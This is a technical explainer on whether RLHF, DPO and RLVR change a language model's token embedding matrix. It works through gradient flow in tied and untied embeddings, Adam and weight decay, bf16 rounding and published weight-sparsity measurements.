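# Does RLHF change a language model's token embeddings, and what survives if it does not?

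## Token embeddings, training stages and what it means to reach a layer

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. Developers apply it after pretraining, the long first phase in which the model gains most of its knowledge from an enormous body of raw text. The model's embedding matrix is a table with one vector (a row of numbers) for each token, which is a word, word piece or symbol that the model handles as one unit. All processing of a text starts from these rows, and pretraining determines their values almost entirely. If pretraining leaves something unwanted in them, such as an association between the name of a group and an insult, RLHF may change the rows that carry it, or it may leave them alone and adjust the rest of the model to work around them.

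RLHF can reach the embedding matrix but usually changes it very little, and it can change behaviour without changing the matrix. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained GPT2-medium, an old 24-layer model, on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations using direct preference optimization (DPO), a close relative of RLHF. On prompts known to provoke extremely toxic text, the model's toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Yet every parameter, including the token embeddings, kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its old value, where 1 means exactly the same direction.

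*Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) compares base models, which have only been pretrained, with their instruct versions, which have also gone through post-training (all training after pretraining). None of the 291 weight arrays in Llama-3.1-8B was byte-for-byte identical in the two versions, so the embedding matrix must have changed too. Studies disagree on how many individual weights change. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that most stay the same during reinforcement learning but few do during supervised training, while Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, found that the two methods change a comparable proportion. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, found that updates to the embedding layer were infrequent, but they studied reinforcement learning on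 mathematics and code, without human feedback.

### One sentence on its way through a model

Before GPT2-medium processes the sentence "The cat sat down.", a tokenizer splits it into five tokens, the four words and the full stop, and replaces each with its index in a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000 entries. The model uses each index to fetch a row from the embedding matrix, which has 1,024 numbers per row and about 51 million in total. Fetching a row involves no calculation; *Dr. Post-Training* (2026) writes the step as a lookup, $W[x]$, where $W$ is the matrix and $x$ the token's index. The row for "cat" is therefore the same whether the text is about pets or the Unix command.

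The row (to which GPT-2 adds a vector for the token's position) becomes the start of the residual stream, the running vector that the model keeps at each token position. Every layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) puts this in one line:

$$h^{i+1} = h^i + F^i(h^i)$$

Here $h^i$ is the stream as it enters layer $i$, and $F^i$ is the computation that layer performs. Each layer's attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, and its multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each position separately. So after the first layer the vector at "sat" can already contain information about "cat", which its embedding row alone could not supply. Twenty-four layers later the output head, also known as the unembedding, turns the last vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and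 the scores are converted into probabilities for the next token. If the model is generating an answer, it picks a token, appends it to the text and looks up that token's embedding row.

The early layers are the first few above the embedding matrix, though no sharp border separates them from the rest. Context first enters the stream in these layers. Any change to the embedding row for "kill" affects how the model handles both a question about murder and one about killing a frozen computer process. RLHF rewards whole answers to particular requests, so one would expect most of the useful change to occur in the layers, where the model can tell the two requests apart. This expectation is based on the network's design, and measurements are needed to determine how far it holds.

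### Tied and untied embeddings

The embedding matrix and the output head have the same dimensions, with one vector per token, so a model can use a single matrix for both. This is called tying the embeddings. Press and Wolf recommended it in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models* (2016), which studied recurrent networks. GPT-2 has tied embeddings, and so do many small and medium-sized recent models, including Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2, according to *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026). Larger models now tend to have two separate, untied matrices. Qwen3 models have tied embeddings up to 4 billion parameters and untied embeddings from 8 billion. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 have untied embeddings at every size.

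In a tied model, the input embeddings and the output head are the same matrix, so any training step that adjusts the output scores through this matrix also changes the input embeddings. In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) tested whether the input or output role shapes the shared matrix more. They compared a tied OLMo-1B with an untied one by fitting a linear map between each pair of matrices and measuring the remaining similarity. The tied matrix had a similarity of 0.719 to the untied output head, but only 0.525 to the untied input matrix. The two OLMo models were trained on different versions of the data, which makes the comparison slightly less reliable, but GPT-Neo and Pythia gave the same ordering (0.637 against 0.507). These results suggest that a tied embedding matrix is to a large extent an output head that is also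 used for input. If post-training changes the matrix, the change may therefore have more to do with which words the model writes than with how it represents the words it receives.

Lopardo and colleagues report that the embedding matrices make up over 73.4% of all parameters in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model but about 9.2% in the 2.8-billion-parameter one. The share of weights that changed across a whole large model therefore reveals little about its embedding matrix, which could differ a good deal from the average without affecting that average much.

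### From pretraining to preferences

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter base model of Olmo 3, an open model family, was trained on about 6 trillion tokens in its main pretraining run. A base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In an example from Nathan Lambert's RLHF Book, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B is given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush and then continues with governors, senators and a list of dated events, while a post-trained model based on Llama 3.1 answers in two sentences and stops.

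Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes next. The model sees example answers and learns to imitate them, still by predicting the next token.

RLHF proper then adds human judgements of quality. OpenAI set the pattern with InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Labellers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The reward model was built from an SFT model by removing the output head. It is a separate network with its own embedding matrix, and changes to that matrix never enter the model that users receive. In the last step, the model being trained, called the policy, writes answers and the reward model scores them. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then adjusts the policy's weights to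 make high-scoring answers more probable.

A policy that chases the score alone can end up producing gibberish that happens to score well. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model, and penalise the policy for departing from it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the whole objective as

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\ y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

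The policy $\pi_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, writes an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ from the prompt set $\mathcal{D}$, and $r_\phi$ is the reward model's score. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities for answers are from those of the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes that difference.

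The KL penalty applies to the probabilities of answers and does not directly limit how far any weight can move, including those in the embedding matrix. Lee and colleagues hypothesize that it still explains why the weights in their experiment moved so little and so evenly. Some recipes omit the penalty, including the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3. Hugging Face's *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)* explains that some developers save money by freezing part of the policy, for example with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. If a developer freezes the embedding matrix, the fact that it does not change is not evidence about the effect of RLHF.

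DPO pursues the same objective without a separate reward model and without sampling answers during training. It trains on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Each step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, both relative to the reference model. Pairs that the policy currently ranks incorrectly get more weight.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps RLHF's sampling but replaces human preference with an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or a program passes its tests. Wu and colleagues call it the dominant paradigm in post-training, and much of the newest evidence on weights comes from it. Applying that evidence to RLHF requires some care because, although the policy update is much the same, RLVR's prompts cover a narrower range of language and its reward has nothing to do with insults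 or dangerous advice.

Developers combine these stages in different ways. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. Apertus 1.5 8B, one of the models in *Represented but misread* (2026), went through SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO and a final alignment stage. Comparing a base model with its instruct version therefore measures the combined effect of several kinds of training. Measuring how much of a change came from preference training requires checkpoints from between the stages, which few developers release.

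The stages also differ greatly in scale. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 used 6 trillion tokens in pretraining, then about 200,000 preference pairs and 105,000 reinforcement learning prompts. DeepSeek R1, which popularized RLVR, used 2.8 million GPU hours for pretraining and 147,000 for reinforcement learning, according to the RLHF Book. Given those proportions alone, it would not be surprising if post-training changed the embeddings only slightly, although post-training's share of computing has grown since.

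### What "early token representation" can mean

The "early" part of a language model can mean at least three things. The first is the embedding row, a stored vector that doesn't depend on context. The second is the residual stream in the early layers, which the model computes anew for each text from the embedding rows, the neighbouring tokens and the weights of the layers below that point. The third is the first few tokens of an answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training changes a model's output probabilities mainly over these first tokens, which is a finding about positions in the output, not layers. What RLHF does to token embeddings is a question about the stored rows and the early residual stream.

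### Four meanings of "reach"

The claim that RLHF "reaches" a layer is equally imprecise. It can mean that the layer receives a gradient, that the stored weights change, that the vectors in the early layers change, or that the unwanted content is gone. Only the last would settle the safety question, and none of the others implies it.

A gradient gives the direction in which the training algorithm should adjust each weight. It can reach a weight without changing it, either because the adjustment is too small for the number format to record or because the developer has frozen the matrix. In the embedding matrix, the lookup sends a gradient only to the rows of tokens that occur in the training batch. Even a strong gradient carries information only about the answers under training, so the reward does not directly discourage an association that no answer expresses.

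Post-training can change a model's weights without removing the content stored in them. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* describes the typical change as a small, correlated shift that touches every array in a block of the network and preserves what the block does. Larger changes do not guarantee removal either. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) finds substantial restructuring of the output head between the base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, yet reports that problematic content from pretraining persisted through RLHF in all the cases it examined. That evidence concerns directions in the output head and does not establish that the model would act on them.

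The early-layer vectors can change while the embedding matrix stays identical, since a change in the first layer's own weights is sufficient. Such a change can still preserve the differences between words. Adding the same fixed vector to the stream at every position, for example, changes all the vectors but none of the differences between them. Something close to this happened in later layers in the GPT-2 experiment. Lee and colleagues found that DPO had shifted the residual stream so that it activated the MLP's toxic vectors less often. The toxic vectors themselves had not changed, and they concluded that the model had bypassed the ability to produce toxic text, not lost it. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) describes a similar recurring theme across other studies, in which behaviour changes a lot while internal representations change little, though its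 own data do not test this.

Content is gone only if it can't be recovered by rewording the prompt, training the model a little further or using a probe (a small classifier trained on the model's internal vectors). This is hard to establish, because a failed attempt at recovery may only mean that the attempt was poor. A refusal doesn't establish it either. If an association is in the embedding rows themselves, though, it remains there as long as the rows keep their old values. Measurements of the weights can therefore show that content in the embedding matrix has survived, but they can't by themselves show that it is gone.

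## How a reward signal travels back to the embedding matrix

The effect of reward training on an embedding row depends mainly on whether the model ties its embeddings. In an untied model, a token's row receives no gradient unless the token appears in the training batch, whereas in a tied model every row receives a gradient at every step. The optimizer and the number format then determine whether the gradient changes the stored values.

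### From a reward to the output scores

The training algorithm first converts the reward for an answer into an advantage, which is positive if the answer did better than expected and negative if it did worse. PPO estimates what to expect with an additional network. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm for RLVR, samples several answers to the same prompt and compares them with one another. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange*, give a correct mathematical answer a reward $R$ of 1 and a wrong one −1, and compute the advantage of answer $i$ as

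$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

If two of eight answers are correct, each of the two gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each of the other six gets about −0.58. If all eight are correct, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, whether or not it affected the result.

The algorithm then adjusts the weights to raise $A \log p(y_t)$ for each token $y_t$ of each answer, where $p(y_t)$ is the probability the model gave that token. The reward enters only as the multiplier $A$, which determines whether the update pushes the token's probability up or down and how strongly. The rest of the gradient comes from the text the model wrote.

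Let $h_t$ be the model's last hidden vector at the position where it predicts $y_t$, and let $U_v$ be the row of the output head for token $v$. The score of $v$ is the dot product $U_v \cdot h_t$, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities $p_t(v)$. Differentiating with respect to a score gives

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial (U_v \cdot h_t)}\, A \log p_t(y_t) = A\,\big(\mathbb{1}[v = y_t] - p_t(v)\big)$$

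where $\mathbb{1}[v = y_t]$ is 1 for the token the model chose and 0 for all others. With a positive advantage, the chosen token's score goes up by an amount that depends on how unlikely it was, and every other score goes down in proportion to its probability. A negative advantage reverses all the signs.

Confident predictions therefore contribute little to the gradient. If the model gave the chosen token a probability of 0.99, the error on its score is only 0.01 times the advantage. If the probability was 0.3, the error is 0.7 times the advantage. When Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on mathematics, they found that the tokens with large gradients were mostly ones the model was uncertain about. After the fast early gains, more than 99% of tokens changed in probability by less than 0.06 after an update.

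The same formula covers the other kinds of post-training, with a different multiplier. In SFT it is 1 for every token of the example answer. In DPO it is positive for the preferred answer and equally large but negative for the rejected one. PPO and GRPO also clip the objective, which sets a token's gradient to zero once its probability has moved far enough in the rewarded direction. If developers use a KL penalty, it adds another error spread over the whole vocabulary.

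### From the scores down to an embedding row

The error on the scores leads to two gradients. One goes to the output head, where the row for token $v$ receives

$$g^{\text{out}}_v = \sum_t A_t\,\big(\mathbb{1}[v = y_t] - p_t(v)\big)\, h_t$$

summed over all predictions in the batch, with $A_t$ the advantage of the answer to which prediction $t$ belongs. A softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero, so in principle no row is left out.

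The other gradient goes down into the network. At the top of the residual stream it is

$$A_t\,\Big(U_{y_t} - \sum_v p_t(v)\, U_v\Big)$$

which is the chosen token's output row minus the average of all output rows, weighted by their probabilities. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients from the output downwards, carries this error through every layer. Through attention the error also spreads to earlier positions, including those in the prompt. The error $\delta_s$ that arrives at the bottom of the network at position $s$ is therefore a sum over all the predictions that used that position. An embedding row collects the errors from each position where its token $k$ was the input:

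$$g^{\text{in}}_k = \sum_{s\,:\,x_s = k} \delta_s$$

If token $k$ occurs nowhere in the batch, the sum has no terms and the gradient is exactly zero.

The architecture gives no general reason for the signal to fade on its way down through dozens of layers. The layers only add to the residual stream, so part of the error travels straight down it without passing through any layer's computation. *Rethinking Local Learning* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) treats the full-depth path as the default in both SFT and GRPO, and proposes a method that cuts it at the network's midpoint.

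An untied model uses $g^{\text{in}}$ for the embedding matrix and $g^{\text{out}}$ for the output head. In a tied model the shared matrix receives the sum of the two:

$$g_k = g^{\text{in}}_k + g^{\text{out}}_k$$

Press and Wolf derived the same division in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models* for recurrent networks trained on ordinary text, which corresponds to an advantage of 1 for every token. In their untied model, each prediction updates only the current word's input row but every row of the output matrix. They concluded that a tied matrix should develop much like an output matrix. A transformer spreads the input-side gradient over the whole context, but tokens absent from the context still receive none. In tied models, Shi and colleagues treat the two matrices as separate, because gradients from the output head would otherwise bypass their method's midpoint boundary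 and update the input embeddings.

Lopardo and colleagues tracked the size of the two contributions during pretraining. After 20,000 steps in an untied OLMo-1B, the output head had a cosine similarity of about 0.56 to its random starting values, compared with 0.87 for the input matrix. In the tied model, the gradient from the output side dominated the shared matrix early in training. The difference comes mostly from the first few thousand steps, after which the two untied matrices change at similar rates, so these results are weak evidence for the same imbalance in post-training.

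Which tokens are absent from a batch depends on the model's own answers as well as the prompts. At the start of reinforcement learning, a base model writes some out-of-place words. Deng and colleagues list "ornament", "pornography" and "flirt" among the generated tokens whose uncertainty fell most in the early phase of a run that used only mathematics problems. Such words occasionally receive an input-side gradient, but they stop receiving it as the answers become tidier.

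### A four-token example

Suppose a model has only four tokens, "the", "cat", "saw" and "dog", with two numbers per embedding row:

- the = (1, 0)
- cat = (0, 1)
- saw = (0, −1)
- dog = (0.5, 1)

The model's single layer adds up the embedding rows of all the tokens so far. For the prompt "the cat saw", the last hidden vector is (1, 0) + (0, 1) + (0, −1) = (1, 0). The model samples "the" as the next token, and the answer has an advantage of 1. The token "dog" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

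We start the untied model's output head with the same numbers as its embedding matrix so that the two designs are comparable. Both models then give the scores 1, 0, 0 and 0.5, which the softmax converts into the probabilities in the table.

The error passed down is the row for "the" minus the weighted average of all four rows, or about (0.44, −0.26). Because the layer only adds its inputs, each of the three input positions receives this same error. On the output side, the row for "the" receives (1 − 0.427) × (1, 0), or about (0.57, 0), and the row for each other token receives minus that token's probability times (1, 0).

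| Token | Probability | Gradient for the embedding row, untied | Gradient for the shared row, tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.427 | (0.44, −0.26) | (1.02, −0.26) |
| cat | 0.157 | (0.44, −0.26) | (0.29, −0.26) |
| saw | 0.157 | (0.44, −0.26) | (0.29, −0.26) |
| dog | 0.259 | (0, 0) | (−0.26, 0) |

With plain gradient steps and a learning rate of 0.1, the embedding of "dog" stays at exactly (0.5, 1) in the untied model but moves to about (0.474, 1) in the tied model. This also slightly changes how the tied model processes "dog" as input, although it received no text about dogs.

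The change to "dog" is proportional to the hidden vector after "the cat saw". It makes "dog" a less likely continuation of those words and is unrelated to what the model associates with dogs. If the vocabulary contained other absent words, this one prediction would push them all in the same direction, each in proportion to its probability. Two absent words with equal probabilities would move by the same amount, so the difference between their rows would not change. A real batch contains many contexts, and different words are plausible in each, so their movements differ. Still, if this part of the gradient weakens an association that no answer expresses, it does so by accident.

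The pushes on absent words also partly cancel. In GRPO, the advantages within a group sum to zero. All the answers in a group have the same hidden vector and probabilities at the first position, so the pushes there on a token that none of them chose also sum to zero, provided the algorithm weights the answers equally. Later positions differ from answer to answer, so the cancellation is only partial. DPO has the same property because the preferred and rejected answers start from the same prompt. In SFT, the multiplier is always positive, so each prediction pushes every unchosen row away from the current hidden vector. On this reasoning, SFT should push the absent rows of a tied model more steadily.

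### What Adam does with a small gradient

In a real vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, an absent word may have a probability of one in a million or far less, and its gradient is correspondingly tiny. Plain gradient descent would barely change its embedding. But developers almost always train language models with Adam, which divides each weight's gradient by a measure of that gradient's recent size, so a tiny gradient can still produce a much larger change.

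Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, $m$ of the gradient and $v$ of its square, and changes the weight by

$$\Delta w = \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a small constant, usually $10^{-8}$. If the gradient has the constant value $g$, then $m$ is $g$ and $\sqrt{v}$ is $|g|$, so the step is about $\eta$ whatever the size of $g$. In the four-token example, Adam's first step would move the first number of "dog" exactly as far as the first number of "the", despite a gradient only a quarter as large.

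A steady gradient of $10^{-6}$ therefore still produces 99% of a full step. At a learning rate of $3\times10^{-6}$, 400 such steps add up to 0.0012, or 6% of a weight of 0.02. The rescaling stops working when the gradient is much smaller than $\epsilon$. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) calculate in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* that a gradient of $10^{-12}$ produces a step of only about $3\times10^{-10}$ at the same learning rate. Four hundred of those steps add up to about $1.2\times10^{-7}$, which is too small to change a weight of 0.02 stored in a common 16-bit format.

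A gradient's steadiness matters as much as its size. When a gradient keeps changing sign, $m$ averages out to almost zero while $v$ does not, so the weight barely moves. In a tied model, the gradients on absent rows are probably somewhere between steady and sign-changing, given the partial cancellation in GRPO and DPO. Finding out where would require measuring them on an actual run.

In an untied embedding matrix, the row of a token that has never appeared in the run has $m = 0$, so Adam does not move it. If the token then appears once, several thousand steps into training, the update is large because Adam divides by the square root of $v$, which is still close to zero. With PyTorch's default settings, which keep 90% of $m$ and 99.9% of $v$ at each step, the row first moves by about 3.2 times the learning rate. It keeps drifting in the same direction for dozens of steps, even though the token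 does not reappear, for a total of roughly 32 times the learning rate.

Miahi and Belilovsky studied an extreme version of this pattern, with 100,000 nearly zero gradients followed by a series of large ones. The step grew to 6.57 times the learning rate after 12 large gradients, against a theoretical limit of 10, and then shrank. They constructed the sequence to show how hard it is to approach the limit, which is a fair conclusion for a typical weight. But the row of a rare token in an untied matrix has a similar gradient history.

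### Weight decay on unseen rows

Weight decay shrinks weights slightly at each step to discourage large values. In AdamW, the version of Adam that developers commonly use, it works separately from the gradient and multiplies each weight by $1 - \eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the decay coefficient. If the developer applies it to the embedding matrix, it therefore shrinks even the rows that get no gradient.

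At learning rates typical of reinforcement learning the effect is negligible. With $\eta = 10^{-6}$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, a row loses one ten-millionth of its length per step, which comes to 0.01% over 1,000 steps. Pretraining uses much higher rates and many more steps. At $\eta = 3\times10^{-4}$, held constant for 100,000 steps, an unseen row shrinks to $(1 - 3\times10^{-5})^{100{,}000}$, or about 5% of its original length. (This is one reason why under-trained tokens, which pretraining text almost never contained, can have unusually short rows.)

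Weight decay shrinks all the numbers in a row by the same factor, which shortens the row without changing its direction. The row's cosine similarity with its old value therefore remains 1, its cosine similarity to every other row is unaffected, and whatever its direction encoded is preserved.

### Rounding in bf16

The calculations so far treat weights as exact numbers. In practice models run in bf16, a 16-bit format with 8 bits for the exponent and 7 for the fraction. It can represent only 128 values between one power of two and the next, so the gaps between neighbouring values grow with the size of the weight.

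A realistic size for an embedding entry is 0.02. Lopardo and colleagues found that the rows of OLMo-1B's untied input matrix had lengths of about 0.8 to 1.0 after 10,000 steps of pretraining, and each row has 2,048 entries, so a typical entry is about that size. Between 1/64 and 1/32, the range that contains 0.02, neighbouring bf16 values are $2^{-13}$ apart, or about $1.2\times10^{-4}$. The interval of numbers that round to a given bf16 value is called its rounding cell. A weight in the middle of a cell has to move $6.1\times10^{-5}$ to leave it. Adam's usual step at a learning rate of $3\times10^{-6}$ covers about a twentieth of that distance, so the weight needs about 21 steps in the same direction before its stored value changes.

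Whether those 21 steps add up depends on how the developer stores the weights during training. Pure bf16 training keeps only the 16-bit copy, so each step's new value is rounded back to the old one, and the weight would stay at 0.02 no matter how many such steps it took. In the more usual mixed-precision training, the optimizer keeps a 32-bit master copy of each weight and makes a new bf16 copy for each pass through the model. The master copy accumulates the small steps, and on the 21st the bf16 copy changes to the next value it can represent.

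When post-training starts from a model released in bf16, each master weight begins exactly on a bf16 value, in the middle of the cell of numbers that round to it. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and a decay of 0.1, weight decay alone would take about 30,000 steps to push a weight of 0.02 out of its cell. After 1,000 steps, an embedding row with no gradient would therefore look unchanged in bf16, even though its master copy had shrunk. A rare token's row in an untied model may show a change in bf16, because the drift of 32 learning rates after a single late appearance comes to $9.5\times10^{-5}$ at a learning rate of $3\times10^{-6}$, enough to move a weight of 0.02 from mid-cell into the next cell.

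Rounding can slow learning as well as hide changes from someone comparing two files. Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training*, compared direct bf16 updates with 32-bit master copies in SFT, DPO and RLVR on models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Halving a low learning rate roughly halves the improvement from one step with master copies, but their analysis predicts that it cuts the improvement to about a quarter with direct bf16 updates, because each update is half as large and rounding discards more of it. Stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random so that the result is correct on average, should remove this extra loss. Chen and colleagues trained only the transformer blocks, so they have no result for the embedding matrix, but the rounding arithmetic is the same for every matrix.

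### Gradients and stored changes in actual training runs

Miahi and Belilovsky measured both the gradients that arrive and the changes that survive rounding. They used GRPO to train five instruct models on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems: Qwen2.5 with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, Llama-3.2 with 3 billion and Gemma-3 with 4 billion. They trained each model with four random seeds, for 400 steps per run at a learning rate of $3\times10^{-6}$. The reward was 70% for a correct final answer and 30% for format. They used no KL penalty and no weight decay. This is RLVR, which uses no human feedback, but they cite earlier work that found a similar pattern in RLHF with PPO.

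About 99% of all weights received a non-zero gradient at each step, but about 99% were unchanged from one step to the next, because rounding to bf16 erased nearly all of the updates. The share of unchanged weights varied little between models and never fell below 98%.

They explain this with the same arithmetic as the example above. A bf16 weight typically changes only if the update is at least about 1/256 of the weight's magnitude. At their learning rate, Adam's usual step reaches that fraction only for weights with magnitudes below about 0.00077. In all the model families they examined, about 96% of weights are larger than that, and the median magnitude is around 0.012.

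The course of training supports this account. The learning rate rose from zero over the first 20 steps, and the share of unchanged weights dipped just as the rate reached its full value, then recovered. Raising the rate further changed more weights, but above roughly $5\times10^{-6}$ training became unstable. Miahi and Belilovsky also cite a finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that the effect disappears when all of training runs in 32 bits. All of these results are for Adam, the only optimizer Miahi and Belilovsky tested.

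The paper's main text describes 32-bit master copies of the weights, but an appendix refers to the main results as pure bf16. This discrepancy hardly matters for the share of weights that change in one step, since a separate run of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, explicitly with master copies, left more than 99.4% unchanged per step. It would matter for the total change over 400 steps, because master copies accumulate small updates that pure bf16 permanently loses.

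The share of weights that change in one step can't be multiplied by the number of steps to get the share that change over a whole run. If a new random 1% of weights changed at each step, about 72% would still be the same after 32 steps, but Miahi and Belilovsky found about 97%. Either the same weights change repeatedly, as one would expect of very small ones, or weights near the edge of a cell cross it and return. Measuring the total change therefore requires comparing the checkpoints from the start and end of training.

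These runs also offer a rough check of the derivation. Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and the two small versions of Qwen2.5 have tied input and output matrices, while the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 has separate ones. The derivation predicts a gradient for every row in the four tied models and a gradient of exactly zero for the rows of absent tokens in the untied model.

The tied models fit this explanation. In the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the shared matrix makes up more than a quarter of all weights, and answers to mathematics problems use only a small part of its vocabulary of roughly 152,000 tokens. If the unused tokens had received no gradient, far more than 1% of the gradients would have been zero.

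The untied 7B model is harder to reconcile with the derivation. Its input matrix has about 545 million weights, some 7% of the total. Each batch had 512 answers of at most 2,048 tokens. If these used 10,000 different tokens, which seems a generous estimate for mathematics, the other rows would have zero gradients, and about 7% of the whole model's gradients would be zero. Yet Miahi and Belilovsky write that zeros stayed below 1% regardless of the model. The 7B model could meet that limit only if every batch contained about 131,000 different tokens, which is implausible.

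The lookup is unlikely to explain the figure, because a row that the model never fetched cannot affect its output and so cannot have a gradient. The count may have left out the embedding matrix, or a general statement in the text may ignore one exception, but both explanations are guesses. Counting the zeros in the 7B model's input matrix separately would settle the question. Another test is to compare the weights before and after a run of the 7B model. Without weight decay, the input row of any token that never occurred in the run should be bit-for-bit identical, even in the 32-bit master copy.

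## Comparing weights before and after post-training

Some developers release a model at several stages of its training, so anyone can measure the effect of a stage by subtracting one file from the next. The usual summary is update sparsity, the share of weights whose value is the same in both files:

$$\text{sparsity}(\theta^0,\theta^1) = 1 - \frac{\lVert \theta^1 - \theta^0 \rVert_0}{n}$$

Here $\theta^0$ and $\theta^1$ are the model's $n$ weights before and after the stage, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_0$ counts the non-zero differences. A weight that moved by one rounding step counts the same as one that doubled.

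By this measure, reinforcement learning and preference training usually change far fewer weights than SFT does. But most published counts cover whole models or the transformer layers, and the few results for the embedding matrix conflict.

### Counts for whole models

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues compared public checkpoints in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, treating two values as equal if they differed by no more than $10^{-5}$. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of weights stayed the same after reinforcement learning or preference training, compared with 6% to 15% after SFT. DPO left 81.4% of weights unchanged in the 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, an open model built on Llama 3.1, and 95.2% in the 70-billion-parameter version. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to more than 8,000 steps of RLVR, 86.0% of weights were unchanged.

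The training method only partly explains how many weights change. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that training changes few weights when the answers resemble what the model would already write. SFT on answers sampled from Qwen2.5-Math-7B left 91.2% of its weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar answers left only about 7% unchanged in the models they checked. The KL penalty made almost no difference in their GRPO test (69.8% unchanged with it, 68.8% without), which counts against Lee and colleagues' suggestion that the penalty keeps the weights from changing. Mukherjee and colleagues did not isolate the effect of the learning rate, which Miahi and Belilovsky point out is typically lower in reinforcement learning than in SFT.

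Longer training does not necessarily change many more weights. In a run of PRIME, a reinforcement learning method for mathematics and code, the share of unchanged weights fell at first, then settled at around 80%. *PRISM* (2026) followed two other model families for up to 960 steps and found that most of the total change happened in the first 200 to 400.

Mukherjee and colleagues also broke the changes down by layer for one DPO model and one PRIME model. The share of unchanged weights was similar in every transformer layer and in nearly every matrix within a layer. The exception was the normalization weights, which rescale the residual stream before a layer processes it. These hardly changed, which rounding could explain. Normalization weights are often close to 1, where neighbouring bf16 values are at least 0.004 apart. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, it takes about 2,000 steps in the same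 direction to change the stored value of such a weight.

The breakdown covers the transformer layers but not the embedding matrix or the output head, so the finding that nearly all matrices change to a similar extent can't be applied to the embeddings. The whole-model totals don't show whether the embeddings changed either. For example, SFT left 6.8% of Llama-3.1-8B's weights unchanged, and the input embedding matrix makes up about 6.5% of the model, so the unchanged weights could include all of that matrix or none of it.

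### How the tolerance affects the count

*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed that a fixed tolerance is unreliable for bf16 weights. Below a magnitude of about 0.002, neighbouring bf16 values are less than $10^{-5}$ apart, so a weight can change to a different stored value and still count as unchanged under a tolerance of $10^{-5}$. Even a weight that doubles from $10^{-6}$ to $2\times10^{-6}$, a change of more than 100 rounding steps, counts as unchanged.

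Zhu and colleagues also describe the opposite error, in which two numbers differ by more than the tolerance but round to the same bf16 value. That can't happen when both files already hold bf16 values, as Mukherjee and colleagues' did, so for those models the fixed tolerance can only overstate the share of unchanged weights. It does so among the smallest weights, which reinforcement learning's small steps can most easily change.

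Zhu and colleagues instead count a weight as unchanged if

$$|\hat w - w| \le 10^{-3}\,\max(|w|, |\hat w|)$$

where $w$ and $\hat w$ are its values before and after training. Two different bf16 values always differ by more than 0.39% of the larger one, so a threshold of 0.1% accepts only identical values. By this measure RLVR left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged and SFT left 0.6% to 18.8%.

Wu and colleagues, who kept the $10^{-5}$ tolerance, also measured two of the RLVR models. They found that 77.4% of weights were unchanged in DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, and 70.3% in DeepCoder, its counterpart for code. Zhu and colleagues found 53.8% and 45.5%. For these small models, the choice of tolerance changes the result by about 24 percentage points.

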